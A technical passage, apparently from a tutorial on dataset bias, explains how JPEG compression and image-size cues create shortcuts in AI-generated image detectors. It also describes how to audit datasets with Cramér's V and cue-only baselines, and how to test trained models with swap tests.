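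*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) documents this mismatch in six datasets commonly used to train or test such detectors. In five of them, the real pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs. In the sixth, everything is a PNG, but most of the real pictures were JPEGs before being resized and resaved, so the difference doesn't show in the file names. Two of the six include celebrity portraits from the CelebA collections, so the problem extends to faces.

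Their main case is GenImage, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs and a similar number of generated pictures. The photographs come from ImageNet, and many show animals. Eight generators produced the other half from ImageNet's class names, so that both halves would show the same kinds of things. GenImage has one subset per generator, and the standard test is to train a detector on one subset and measure its accuracy on all eight. The usual network, a convolutional model called ResNet50, is almost perfect on the generator it was trained on and much worse on most of the others.

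Most ImageNet photographs have a quality factor of 96. Even compression that light was enough to create the shortcut.

### Two experiments, and why both are needed

Grommelt and colleagues first tested detectors trained on the published version of GenImage on compressed pictures. At quality 95, accuracy averaged 53.9 per cent over all pairs of training and test generators, when guessing gives 50. The detectors still recognised photographs as real, but they now labelled most generated pictures real too, and these made up almost all the errors. If a detector gets every photograph right and half the test set is generated, an accuracy of 53.9 per cent means it catches only about 8 per cent of the generated pictures.

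Image degradation, rather than a shortcut, could explain this result. Generators leave faint, regular patterns in fine detail, and compression may have removed the patterns that the detectors relied on.

To rule this out, the researchers compressed face photographs from FFHQ, a collection of PNG files, because real photographs have no generator patterns to destroy. If compression only destroyed evidence of generation, it should have made little difference to the detector's output on these photographs. The results below are for the detector trained on Midjourney's pictures.

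| Format of the real faces | Labelled real | Labelled generated |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% | 19.55% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% | 5.16% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% | 1.07% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The detector mistook almost one in five lossless photographs for generated images, and imperceptible compression reduced that to one in twenty. Accuracy rose even though compression degraded the photographs, which is hard to explain unless the detector associated compression with the label "real".

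The FFHQ result matters because compression also pushed generated pictures towards the same label in the first experiment. The FFHQ result would not be enough by itself either, since a detector that simply works better on compressed faces would be no cause for concern.

FFHQ's faces measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the same size as Midjourney's pictures, which may explain some of the false alarms in the first row. But size cannot explain why the false alarms disappear, because it is the same in every row. The photographs also come from Flickr, where most uploads are JPEGs, so many were probably compressed before they were saved as lossless files. Compression traces that survived resizing might have helped the detector label 80 per cent of the faces real from the start. If so, the table understates the effect of compression.

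### Picture size as a second cue

Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one size, from 128 × 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024 × 1,024 for Midjourney, whereas photographs vary and are often around 450 pixels across. The software resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before ResNet50 receives it, but resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. A 450-pixel photograph shrinks by a factor of 2.0 and a 256-pixel picture from the generator GLIDE by only 1.14, so their fine detail differs afterwards. Resizing also squeezes photographs that aren't square more along one side than the other.

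Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors used image size as a cue by sorting photographs by size and measuring how often each detector recognised them as real. They used detectors retrained without the compression cue, because the original ones recognised nearly all JPEG photographs as real, whatever their size. The BigGAN detector made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. In both cases, the errors were concentrated among photographs similar in size to the generator's output. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, whose pictures measure 512 × 512, showed no clear trend. Most photographs in the collection are close to that size, so size was a poor cue for those detectors.

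### The corrected training set

To remove the compression cue, the researchers kept only photographs with a quality factor of 96, chose an equal number of generated pictures and compressed those at 96 too. Average accuracy on test pictures compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9 to 67.2 per cent, but at quality 60 it rose only from 50.6 to 55.1 per cent. The shortcut therefore caused some of the original failure, but much of the weakness under heavy compression remained, as one would expect if compression also destroys genuine differences between photographs and generated pictures.

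They then also controlled for size, for the three generators that produce 512 × 512 pictures. They kept photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on both sides and cropped everything to 450 before resizing to 224. They also matched the number of real and generated pictures within each ImageNet class. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

| Network | Trained on GenImage as published | Trained on the corrected set | Gain |
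|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.68% | 82.74% | 11.06 points |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% | 11.74 points |

The percentages are average accuracies over all eight generators. Swin-T is a transformer, unlike ResNet50, so the gain isn't limited to convolutional networks. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, another 512-pixel generator, which suggests that part of their earlier accuracy there came from the shared image size.

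The 11-point gain reflects all the changes together, including the new cropping and class matching, so it does not show how much each cue hurt performance. Grommelt and colleagues had expected that removing the compression cue from training would lower scores on the published test sets, where the cue still works for every generator, but scores rose. They suggest two explanations. A detector deprived of the shortcut may learn more robust traces of generation. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEGs may imitate JPEG traces, so the biased detectors may have learned to separate true compression traces from one generator's imitation of them, a distinction that carries over poorly to other generators.

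The corrected set still has two known differences between its classes. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of images from the web, while the photographs come from ImageNet, so the generated images and the photographs may differ in style. Some generators also add a hidden fingerprint to their output. The researchers recommend training a detector on the photographs used to train its generator.

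### Pairing each photograph with a generated copy of itself

Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) present a method called B-Free in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They start from 51,517 photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and regenerate each one with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They use the generator's inpainting mode, which normally redraws a masked part of a picture, but leave the mask empty, so the output shows the same scene as the original and differs mainly in the traces of generation. They call these copies self-conditioned.

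They also make versions in which the generator replaces one object with another, and in some of these they restore the original pixels everywhere outside the new object. Such a picture is labelled "generated" although most of its area has the same compression history as a photograph, so a rule based on compression traces across the picture would misclassify it. The detector examines crops of 504 × 504 pixels without resizing, which avoids the resampling traces that revealed image size in GenImage.

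Guillaro and colleagues compared ways of making the generated half of the training set, using the same network each time. They report AUC and balanced accuracy. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random generated picture higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and generated pictures at a fixed threshold.

| Generated half of the training set | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
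|---|---|---|
| New pictures made from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Photographs passed through the generator's autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Self-conditioned copies | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Self-conditioned copies plus replaced objects | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same with more replacements and stronger augmentation | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Between the first two rows, the AUC hardly changes but balanced accuracy rises by 19 points. The detector trained on text descriptions ranked pictures well within each test set but applied the wrong cut-off. This pattern would appear if some property of a test set, such as its processing, shifted all its scores together. The table doesn't isolate the format cue, though, because every version also trained with random JPEG compression and the rows differ in how closely the content matches.

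Guillaro and colleagues ran a more direct check on their version of GenImage with the compression corrected, which has 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures. B-Free reached 89.3 per cent balanced accuracy, and the best of 15 other detectors reached 79.0 per cent. Several well-known detectors scored near 50 per cent. Guillaro and colleagues expect their method to fail on future generators that work in a completely different way, because all its generated training pictures come from one model.

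### Compressed and lossless photographs compared

Another way to find the cue is to leave the generator alone and change the source of the photographs. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* to check a detector called ZED, which never trains on generated pictures. ZED uses a lossless compression network that has learned from photographs to predict each pixel from its surroundings. For any picture, it compares the actual cost of encoding the pixels, NLL, with the cost that the network expected, H:

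D = NLL − H

The gap D is small if the picture follows the statistics of photographs. ZED's best-performing score is the size of the change in D between half and full resolution. ZED is not trained on generated images, so it cannot have learned a difference in format between real and generated ones.

For comparison they ran DIRE, a detector trained on real and generated bedrooms. It reconstructs a picture with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, and classifies the difference. These are the average AUCs, grouped by the collection that supplied the photographs:

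| Source of photographs | Format | DIRE | ZED |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | JPEG | 99.7% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 99.7% | 85.9% |
| LAION | JPEG | 99.9% | 91.9% |
| LSUN | JPEG | 53.4% | 89.0% |
| FFHQ | lossless | 39.7% | 89.4% |
| RAISE | lossless | 45.5% | 89.3% |

DIRE looks close to perfect on three of the compressed sources and does worse than guessing on both lossless ones. The groups contain different generators, but the drop also appears when the generator is the same. For images generated by SDXL, DIRE's AUC was 99.5 per cent against COCO and 47.1 per cent against RAISE, while ZED's was 99.8 and 99.2 per cent.

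DIRE was at chance with LSUN, whose photographs are also JPEGs, so file format cannot be the only thing that affects its results. ZED is steady on average, but its AUC for DALL·E 3 fell from 98.2 per cent with COCO to 78.1 per cent with RAISE. Cozzolino and colleagues also warn that heavy compression or resizing may make ZED's statistics unreliable.

### Aligned data in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the usual remedy was aligned data, in which each generated picture derives from a real one and shares its content, size and format. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes DDA, which matches the pairs in frequency as well as in pixels, because matching pixels alone left a difference that detectors could use. The paper also cautions that detectors can still overfit to unidentified shortcuts. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026)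 argues that pairs made with a single reconstruction method cover only a narrow range of the traces that generators leave, so it combines several sources of aligned pictures.

Re-encoding can also create a cue. In the data behind *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real pictures were in WebP, another lossy format, and the generated ones were JPEGs. Saving everything as JPEG would still have left a difference between them. The generated pictures already had a grid of 8 × 8 blocks from their first JPEG compression, and the second would have rounded the same blocks again, while the real pictures had lost any such grid in WebP. A detector could then have learned to treat traces of double compression as a sign that a picture was generated.

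In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately introduced the mismatch to separate bias from lack of robustness. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated pictures, then compressed test pictures at many quality levels and recorded how much each score changed. Scores run from 0 for real to 1 for generated.

| Training data | Average shift, real pictures | Average shift, generated pictures |
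|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real pictures compressed, at quality 80 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated pictures compressed, at quality 80 | +0.62 | +0.25 |

In the first row, compression moved the two classes slightly towards each other, as happens when evidence is lost. In the other rows, it moved both classes towards whichever label was associated with compression in training. Accuracy does not always reveal this shift. When Ricker and colleagues compressed real and generated test pictures equally, the two biased detectors had very similar accuracies despite their opposite biases.

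They then tested six published detectors. B-Free was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression, though less so on a second pair of datasets. The scores of two others, AIDE and SPAI, moved strongly towards "real" as compression increased. AIDE's accuracy still improved on one pair of datasets, so a conventional robustness test would have counted the bias in its favour. Each of the six detectors was affected by at least one of the changes they tried, which included resizing, rotation and conversion to grayscale. They left out the Synthbuster pictures made by Adobe's Firefly generator, which were PNG files but had previously been JPEGs. Guillaro and colleagues had chosen Synthbuster as a test collection because its files were supposed to be lossless.

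A mismatch in file format between real and generated images can distort the evaluation even of training-free detectors. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one such detector seemed to improve on GenImage when the images were compressed at quality 50. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression initially harmed them less than it harmed the lossless generated images. Correcting the formats changed this trend, and with it the conclusion about robustness, but did not change the detectors' rankings.

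In the most recent case, all the files are JPEGs of faces. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a combination of detectors on 1,000 FFHQ photographs and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, a generator trained on FFHQ. They looked at the JPEG headers only after a reviewer asked. They checked 250 pictures per class and found that all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another. The step sizes added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces. The Independent JPEG Group's standard luma and colour tables have exactly these combined sums at quality 92 and 98, the same two settings as in the hypothetical dataset of cats and dogs.

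The best single detector had an AUC of 99.6 per cent on these faces. On 80 screenshots, where the real and generated images did not differ in this way, its AUC was 45.6 per cent, and every detector's uncertainty interval included 50 per cent. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the detectors had relied on compression, because the screenshots also differ from the faces in content and in the generators used. To find out, they would have to compress the real and generated faces identically and repeat the test, which they have not done.

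### What did a face detector learn?

*Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that researchers from LinkedIn and the University of California, Berkeley, trained on 30,000 LinkedIn profile photographs and 30,000 generated faces. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of real faces, it caught 98.0 per cent of new faces from the same generators. The researchers believe that it learned something about the structure of generated faces rather than low-level artefacts, mainly because it still worked on low-resolution and compressed pictures, did worse on upside-down faces, and flagged none of the generated pictures that showed something other than a face.

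The compression result is good evidence that the network had not learned to treat every JPEG as real. It caught 94.3 per cent of generated faces at quality 80 and 88.0 per cent at quality 60, whereas the GenImage detectors' performance had largely collapsed at quality 95. But its training set for this test included JPEGs of various qualities, which can teach a network to cope with compression whatever else it relies on. The result shows that this one cue is weak or absent, but it does not show that the network relies on facial structure.

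The evidence from resolution is weaker than it first appears. The network caught 91.9 per cent of generated faces at 128 × 128 pixels, but only after the researchers retrained it at that size. This shows that a network can find useful information in small faces. The original network's detection rate fell quickly when they shrank the pictures, so it may have been using finer detail. Differences in lighting, framing or colour between LinkedIn's photographs and the generators' output would also survive at 128 pixels.

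Turning the faces upside down reduced the share of generated faces detected from 98.0 to 77.7 per cent, while mirroring them left to right changed nothing. Compression traces are much the same either way up, so a network that used only those traces should not have lost 20 points. But Ricker and colleagues found that rotation shifted the scores of all six of their detectors, none of which specialises in faces, so sensitivity to orientation need not come from facial structure. Most of the generated faces were also still detected upside down.

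The network's failure on other subjects suggests that it did not rely only on a generator's fingerprint or on file format. If it had, it should have flagged at least some generated cars and bedrooms. But Aniano Porcile and colleagues note that some of the real profile pictures contained no face, while every generated training picture did. The network could therefore have learned a shortcut based on content, treating any picture without a face as real, and might still use low-level traces whenever a face is present.

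The detector's results were also uneven on generators absent from its training data. It caught 99.5 per cent of faces from one but only 19.4 per cent of Midjourney's. If it had learned a structural flaw common to generated faces, it should have caught more of Midjourney's.

All the real photographs came from LinkedIn and none of the generated ones did, so the source matched the label in every training picture, as in the mugshot study. A fairer test would pass generated faces through LinkedIn's upload process and add real faces from elsewhere. If the detector still separated real from generated faces at a similar rate, LinkedIn's processing could not explain its success. The test would also match the detector's purpose, since a fraudster's generated portrait goes through the same upload process as any other photograph on the site.

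## Checking a dataset before training

A short script can read every JPEG header in a folder before training starts. It would have revealed the two quantisation tables in Singh and colleagues' face collection. Such an audit records each file's properties, compares them between classes, and measures how well those properties alone predict the label.

### Reading the files

The audit should start from the oldest copies available, because every conversion destroys evidence.

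| What to record | Where to find it | Example of a difference between classes |
|---|---|---|
| File format | First bytes of the file (extensions can be wrong) | JPEG photographs, PNG generated pictures |
| Width and height | Header | One class has a single fixed size |
| Quantisation tables | JPEG header | Quality 92 in one class, 98 in the other |
| Chroma subsampling | JPEG header | 4:2:0 from a website, full colour resolution from an editor |
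| Colour mode | Header, and whether the three channels are equal | Infrared pictures of nocturnal species |
| Mean colour and saturation | Pixels | A yellow cast from one studio's lamps |
| Sharpness | Pixels | Small pictures that someone enlarged |

The quality factor is not in the header, but a script can work it out by scaling the standard table for each quality from 1 to 100 and looking for a match with the file's own table. *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed images, reports that this method was correct for all 3,716 test files. Each estimate took 0.0145 milliseconds, so a million would take about 15 seconds, plus the time to open the files. But every test file came from software that uses the standard tables, while cameras and programs such as Photoshop often use their own.

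Ready-made tools can give misleading estimates of JPEG quality. According to *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018), JPEGsnoop gave 97.68 for a file with the standard table for quality 95. ImageMagick estimated quality from the sum of the table's step sizes, so it could report an exact quality factor for a non-standard table whose sum happened to match that of a standard one. It is safer to store the whole table and treat each distinct table as its own category.

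The pixel measurements need only simple formulas. Mean colour is the average of each of the three channels. For saturation, one can average the distance from grey, √[(Cb − 128)² + (Cr − 128)²], which is 54.7 for the light brown pixel used earlier. A common measure of sharpness is the variance, over the whole picture, of

L(x, y) = 4g(x, y) − g(x − 1, y) − g(x + 1, y) − g(x, y − 1) − g(x, y + 1)

where g is the luma. L is zero in flat areas and large at edges and in fine texture.

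Sharpness also depends on the subject. An owl's plumage has more fine detail than a seal's skin at the same quality factor, so a difference in sharpness between these classes is only a reason to check their sources. A measure of the block grid is less sensitive to the subject, because it takes the average brightness step across the borders of the 8 × 8 blocks and subtracts the average step between neighbouring pixels elsewhere in the same picture.

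Pixel measurements are worth taking twice, once on the stored files and once on the cropped and resized pictures the network will receive. A difference that appears in the stored files but not in the network's input is less of a worry.

### Files that someone has re-encoded

A quantisation table describes only the last compression, as *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out. The paper also criticises a draft ISO standard for face images that measured compression by dividing file size by uncompressed size. That method fails if someone converts a JPEG to PNG, because the file grows while the compression damage remains.

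Large public collections also circulate in re-encoded form. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) prepared a version of the full ImageNet collection in which every picture is 224 pixels across. This made the collection much easier to download and use, but anyone auditing that version would find identical dimensions everywhere and could not tell from the headers how the original files were compressed.

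The easiest case is a JPEG that someone saved as a PNG without resizing or cropping it. *JPEG Noises beyond the First Compression Cycle* (2014) estimates the lost step sizes by quantising the decoded picture again with many trial steps and measuring the resulting error. Suppose the original step for some coefficient was 12, so its values lie close to −12, 0, 12 and 24. Trial steps of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 barely change them, whereas a step of 10 turns 12 into 10 and 24 into 20. The best estimate is therefore the largest step that causes almost no error. If heavy compression rounded a coefficient to zero in every block, any large step fits, so the original step cannot be recovered.

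Estimation is harder when a picture has been JPEG-compressed twice. Without a crop in between, both compressions use the same block grid. A crop usually shifts the grid, and a random crop has only a 1 in 64 chance of leaving it in place. *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that aligned and shifted grids leave different traces and in principle need different detectors.

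In *Primary quantization matrix estimation of double compressed JPEG images via CNN* (2019), a neural network estimated the step sizes used in the first compression. For pictures first compressed at quality 75, it was 78 per cent accurate when the grids of the two compressions matched and 63 per cent accurate when they did not. Two older methods managed at most 18 per cent when the grids did not match. *Boosting CNN-based primary quantization matrix estimation of double JPEG images* (2020) found that a coarser second compression erases more of the first, so an audit is least reliable when someone has heavily recompressed good originals.

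Methods that rely on the position of the compression grid fail after an image is resized. *MUG* (2016) describes a quality score that doesn't need the grid's position. The score uses the size of the brightness change at each pixel. Stronger compression leaves fewer distinct values and raises their median.

Another option is to train a classifier to identify compression settings, using pictures whose settings are known. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) compressed each ImageNet picture at a setting chosen at random from six, then trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the output of existing vision networks. With some of these networks it was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Most of the pictures were already JPEGs, so the classifier worked despite some earlier compression.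 An auditor could apply such a classifier to pictures of unknown history, though its accuracy there would be uncertain.

### Measuring the association

For numerical properties such as width or sharpness, the first step is to plot one histogram per class. For categories such as the quantisation table, a cross-table of counts does the same job, and Cramér's V summarises it as one number. Hamada (2025), in *On the maximum of Cramér's V*, gives the usual definition. For a table with r rows, c columns and n images in total,

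V = √(χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1))), with χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over all the cells. A cell's expected count is its row total times its column total divided by n, which is the count we would see if cue and label were unrelated.

Take 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs with two levels of compression quality:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 700 | 300 |
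| Dogs | 500 | 500 |

There are 1,200 high-quality pictures and 800 low-quality ones, so each class would have 600 and 400 respectively if quality were unrelated to class. Each actual count differs from the expected one by 100, which gives χ² = 2 × 100²/600 + 2 × 100²/400 = 83.3, and V = √(83.3/2,000) = 0.20. A program that labels every high-quality picture "cat" and every low-quality picture "dog" gets 700 + 500 = 1,200 right, or 60 per cent.

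In this example, V can be at most 0.82. Even if all 1,000 cats were of high quality, 200 dogs would have to be as well to make up the total of 1,200. People usually describe V as running from 0 to 1, but Hamada disputes that it can always reach 1.

Errors in estimating the cue make V smaller. If a pixel-based method sorts 80 per cent of these pictures into the right quality level, and errs equally often in both classes, it will count 620 high-quality cats instead of 700, while the count of high-quality dogs will stay at 500. V then drops from 0.20 to 0.12. A low V from pixel estimates is therefore less reassuring than one from original headers.

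#### The chance floor

V is almost never zero, even if cue and label are unrelated, because random variation leaves every cell slightly off its expected count. χ² is a sum of squares, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling. The developers of a statistics package work through the consequence on GitHub: χ²/n comes out too high by (r − 1)(c − 1)/n on average. Dividing by the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1, as V does, leaves the larger one. An unrelated cue therefore gives about

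V ≈ √((r − 1)/n)

when the classes, r, outnumber the cue values. For the cats and dogs this floor is √(1/2,000) = 0.02, which hardly matters. For a collection of 200 bird species with 30 pictures each, it is √(199/6,000) = 0.18. A V of 0.18 would mean a noticeable association for the cats and dogs and none at all for the birds.

Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposed a remedy, and found in simulations that it helps most with large tables and small samples. Yanagida, in *Cramer's V*, implements it in code for the statistics language R as

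V' = √( max(0, χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1)) / min(r' − 1, c' − 1) )

where r' = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1), and c' follows the same pattern. For the cats and dogs, V' is 0.203 instead of 0.204.

A more flexible check is to shuffle the labels a thousand times and recompute V after each shuffle. If the real V is well above all the shuffled values, the association is not an accident of sampling. Pictures from one camera-trap burst share both species and settings, so their labels should stay together in the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled values will be too low.

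#### One bad class among many

V is also an average, so it can hide a serious fault in one class. Suppose a collection has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. Half the pictures are high quality in 999 of the classes, and all of them are in the last. Compression then reveals a good deal about that last class, but without random variation V would be only about 0.03, which is also the chance floor for such a collection.

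The solution is to check each class separately. If p is the share of high-quality pictures in the whole collection, and pᵢ the share in a class of nᵢ pictures, then

z = (pᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/nᵢ)

is the number of standard errors between the class and the rest. For the faulty class, z is 0.5/0.0158, or about 32. Among 1,000 classes without any fault, about three would exceed 3 in either direction by chance, so the threshold should be higher than the usual 2 or 3.

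### Associations in ImageNet and LAION

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this association in two versions of ImageNet. They treated each combination of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling as a category and computed V between that category and the class. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the widely used selection of 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, the full collection.

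The paper describes no correction for chance. It calls the values low and hard to interpret, and uses them only to compare the two collections. We can use the sizes of the collections to estimate how much of each value is due to chance. The last column subtracts this amount, the floor, from V, using squares because the squares are additive.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Reported V | Chance floor | V without chance |
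|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | 21,841 | 0.067 | 0.039 | 0.054 |

Chance accounts for about a third of V² in both collections. The rest is too large to be random variation, because in a collection of over a million images, V would rarely be far from the value expected by chance if there were no association. With the chance portion removed, the association is still about 1.4 times as strong in ImageNet-21k as in the other collection.

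This estimate assumes that Stojnić and colleagues counted every image. Very small classes could also affect it, and Ridnik and colleagues note that some ImageNet-21k classes have ten images or fewer. Removing classes with fewer than 500 images would leave 12.4 million images in 11,221 classes, with a floor of 0.030. Repeating the measurement on those images would show whether the small classes affect the comparison.

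Stojnić and colleagues also looked for associations with camera settings in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of the images still carried Exif tags, which record the camera's make and settings. The images had captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

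In a random sample of 6.4 million of these images, V between the topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO speed was 0.255. These combinations may outnumber the topics, in which case the number of combinations sets the chance floor. If the researchers grouped the settings as in their earlier benchmark, there are 9 × 17 × 16 × 16 = 39,168 possible combinations and the floor is at most 0.08, so chance explains little of the association.

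The LAION result for camera settings is five times the ImageNet result for compression, but the two are not directly comparable because the cues, the labels and the number of categories all differ. Only about 2 per cent of the LAION images have Exif tags, and these images may not be typical, since many websites strip the tags. Much of the association between camera settings and labels also reflects how people take photographs rather than how the dataset was collected. Football photographers, for example, stand far from the players and need long lenses.

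### Predicting the label without the content

V deals with one cue at a time and doesn't directly show how useful that cue is. An auditor can measure usefulness directly with a cue-only baseline, which involves withholding the image content, training a simple classifier on what is left, and comparing its accuracy with that of guessing. The colour score that solved much of KinFaceW was a baseline of this kind.

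The easiest check uses file properties to predict the label. For a single property, the best rule predicts the most common label for each value. This rule produced the 60 per cent figure for cats and dogs. For several properties together, such as width, height, file size and quantisation table, a decision tree will find the useful combinations.

The auditor must score the rule on pictures that were not used to choose it. If 6,000 pictures of 200 species were assigned at random to 22 compression settings, predicting the most common species for each setting would be right for about 2 per cent of those same pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. On new pictures, it would do no better than chance. The split between training and test pictures should be random, like the one the developers will use for the network, because the aim is to find out what shortcuts the network could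 use.

#### Gender from mean colour

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a series of such baselines to study which parts of a picture correlate with the gender that annotators or caption writers had assigned to the person in it. The pictures were photographs from COCO and OpenImages, another large general collection. They stress that they do not endorse gender recognition and used it only to study the data.

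Their simplest classifier was a logistic regression on three numbers per picture, the average red, green and blue values. For the other baselines, they trained a ResNet-50 on altered pictures and tested it on pictures altered in the same way. About 69 per cent of the labels in COCO are male, so a program that always predicts "male" would be about 69 per cent accurate. The researchers therefore report AUC, which is 50 per cent for random guessing regardless of class balance.

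| What the classifier received | AUC, COCO | AUC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The picture with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| The picture shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Mean red, green and blue | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The uncertainty of the mean-colour results is 0.4 points, so the cue is certainly present, but it is weak.

Meister and colleagues confirmed the role of colour by comparing colour and grayscale versions of the COCO pictures, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The network reached 61.9 per cent in colour and only 51.9 per cent in grayscale, so shapes were of almost no use at that size.

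Meister and colleagues suspect that the colour cue comes from what people photograph. Many pictures labelled male show a sports field, and many labelled female show a person close up, often with lighter skin. Mean colour reflects both the scene and the image processing, and a baseline above chance doesn't show which is responsible. In an animal dataset, a high average green value could come from a meadow or from one camera's white balance. Looking at the pictures with the highest and lowest scores, as Meister and colleagues did, is a quick way to find out which.

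With the person hidden, a network trained on COCO still reached 60.7 per cent when tested on OpenImages. A second dataset can contain the same cue, so it is not automatically a fair test.

#### Heavily masked pictures

Covering most of the picture removes the subject but leaves any trace that runs across the whole image. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, which stopped vision networks from recognising ImageNet classes. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this leaves a frame about three pixels wide. They used the mask to show that networks can identify camera settings when no subject is visible, rather than to check a dataset. Linear classifiers using features from several of the networks identified the correct camera maker out of nine more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

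An auditor can reverse the test by training a classifier to predict the class from the frame. Success would be a strong warning, but it wouldn't prove that processing is responsible, since the frame may contain grass, water or a dark border like the one on the leopard pictures. The auditor can then remove all colour and fine detail from the frames and retrain the classifier. If it does as well as it did on the full frames, the processing traces probably contribute little.

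### Whether a network will use the cue

These measurements are made without the network that the developers will train, so they cannot show which cues it will rely on. Meister and colleagues say of their own results that finding a cue in a dataset does not guarantee that a model trained for another task will learn it, or that harm will follow if it does. A network given images of the whole person has far better evidence than mean colour, but simplicity bias could still lead it to learn the colour first.

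Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet-21k, where the association with compression is stronger, were more sensitive to compression than networks trained on ImageNet-1k. This fits the idea that networks learn to rely on associations in their training data. But the two datasets also differ in size and classes, and the training recipes differed slightly, so the researchers then trained networks on copies of ImageNet whose compression they controlled.

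Even a clean audit covers only the properties that someone thought to measure, so an audit of compression, size and colour would miss a sharpening filter applied to one class. An audit also can't show whether a particular model will learn a shortcut, because it examines only the files. If one developer randomly blurs and recolours the pictures during training and another uses them unchanged, the same dataset, with a V of 0.20, could lead to a shortcut in the second developer's network but not in the first's.

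## Testing whether a trained model uses the cue

The swap test is the most direct way to find out whether a trained network relies on a cue. The tester changes that cue in a test picture, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. This requires a suspected cue, which an audit of the dataset can supply, and a way to run the network, but not the network's code or training data.

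### The swap test

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which 95 per cent of the cats are in colour and 95 per cent of the dogs are in grayscale. A tester takes new colour photographs of 100 cats and 100 dogs, makes a grayscale copy of each, and runs the network on all 400 pictures. These invented results show how many answers were correct.

| | Colour version | Grayscale version |
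|---|---|---|
| Cats | 96% (aligned) | 70% (conflicting) |
| Dogs | 64% (conflicting) | 94% (aligned) |

Accuracy averages 95 per cent on the aligned pictures and 67 per cent on the conflicting ones, so the accuracy gap is 28 points.

The flip rate compares the two versions of each photograph:

flip rate = photographs whose predicted label changes ÷ all photographs

If the label changed for 28 cats and 34 dogs, the flip rate is 62/200, or 31 per cent. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If turning the pictures grey changed 59 answers from "cat" to "dog" and 3 from "dog" to "cat", the difference is 56 out of 200, or 28 per cent, which is the same as the accuracy gap. These two figures are always equal if every photograph appears in both versions and the classes are the same size.

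A tester can also compute the gap without altering any pictures, by sorting an existing test set into aligned and conflicting ones. But with an alignment rate of 95 per cent, a test set of 1,000 pictures has only 50 conflicting ones, and an accuracy of 67 per cent on 50 pictures could be off by 13 points either way. Those 50 may also differ from the rest in other ways. A badger photographed by day has different lighting and perhaps a different posture from one photographed at night, so the network could fail on it for reasons unrelated to grayscale. A swap test keeps the animal, pose and background the same.

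Software can remove colour from a picture but cannot restore the original colours, and saving a quality-50 JPEG again at quality 95 does not remove the coarse traces left by the first save. The tester should therefore make both versions of each picture from the best original available, which for compression means saving it once at quality 95 and once at quality 50. Comparing an untouched JPEG with a resaved one would also measure the effect of a second compression. The change has to come before any cropping and resizing, as it did in the training pictures, or the network will receive a different trace from the one it learned.

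### Ruling out lost information

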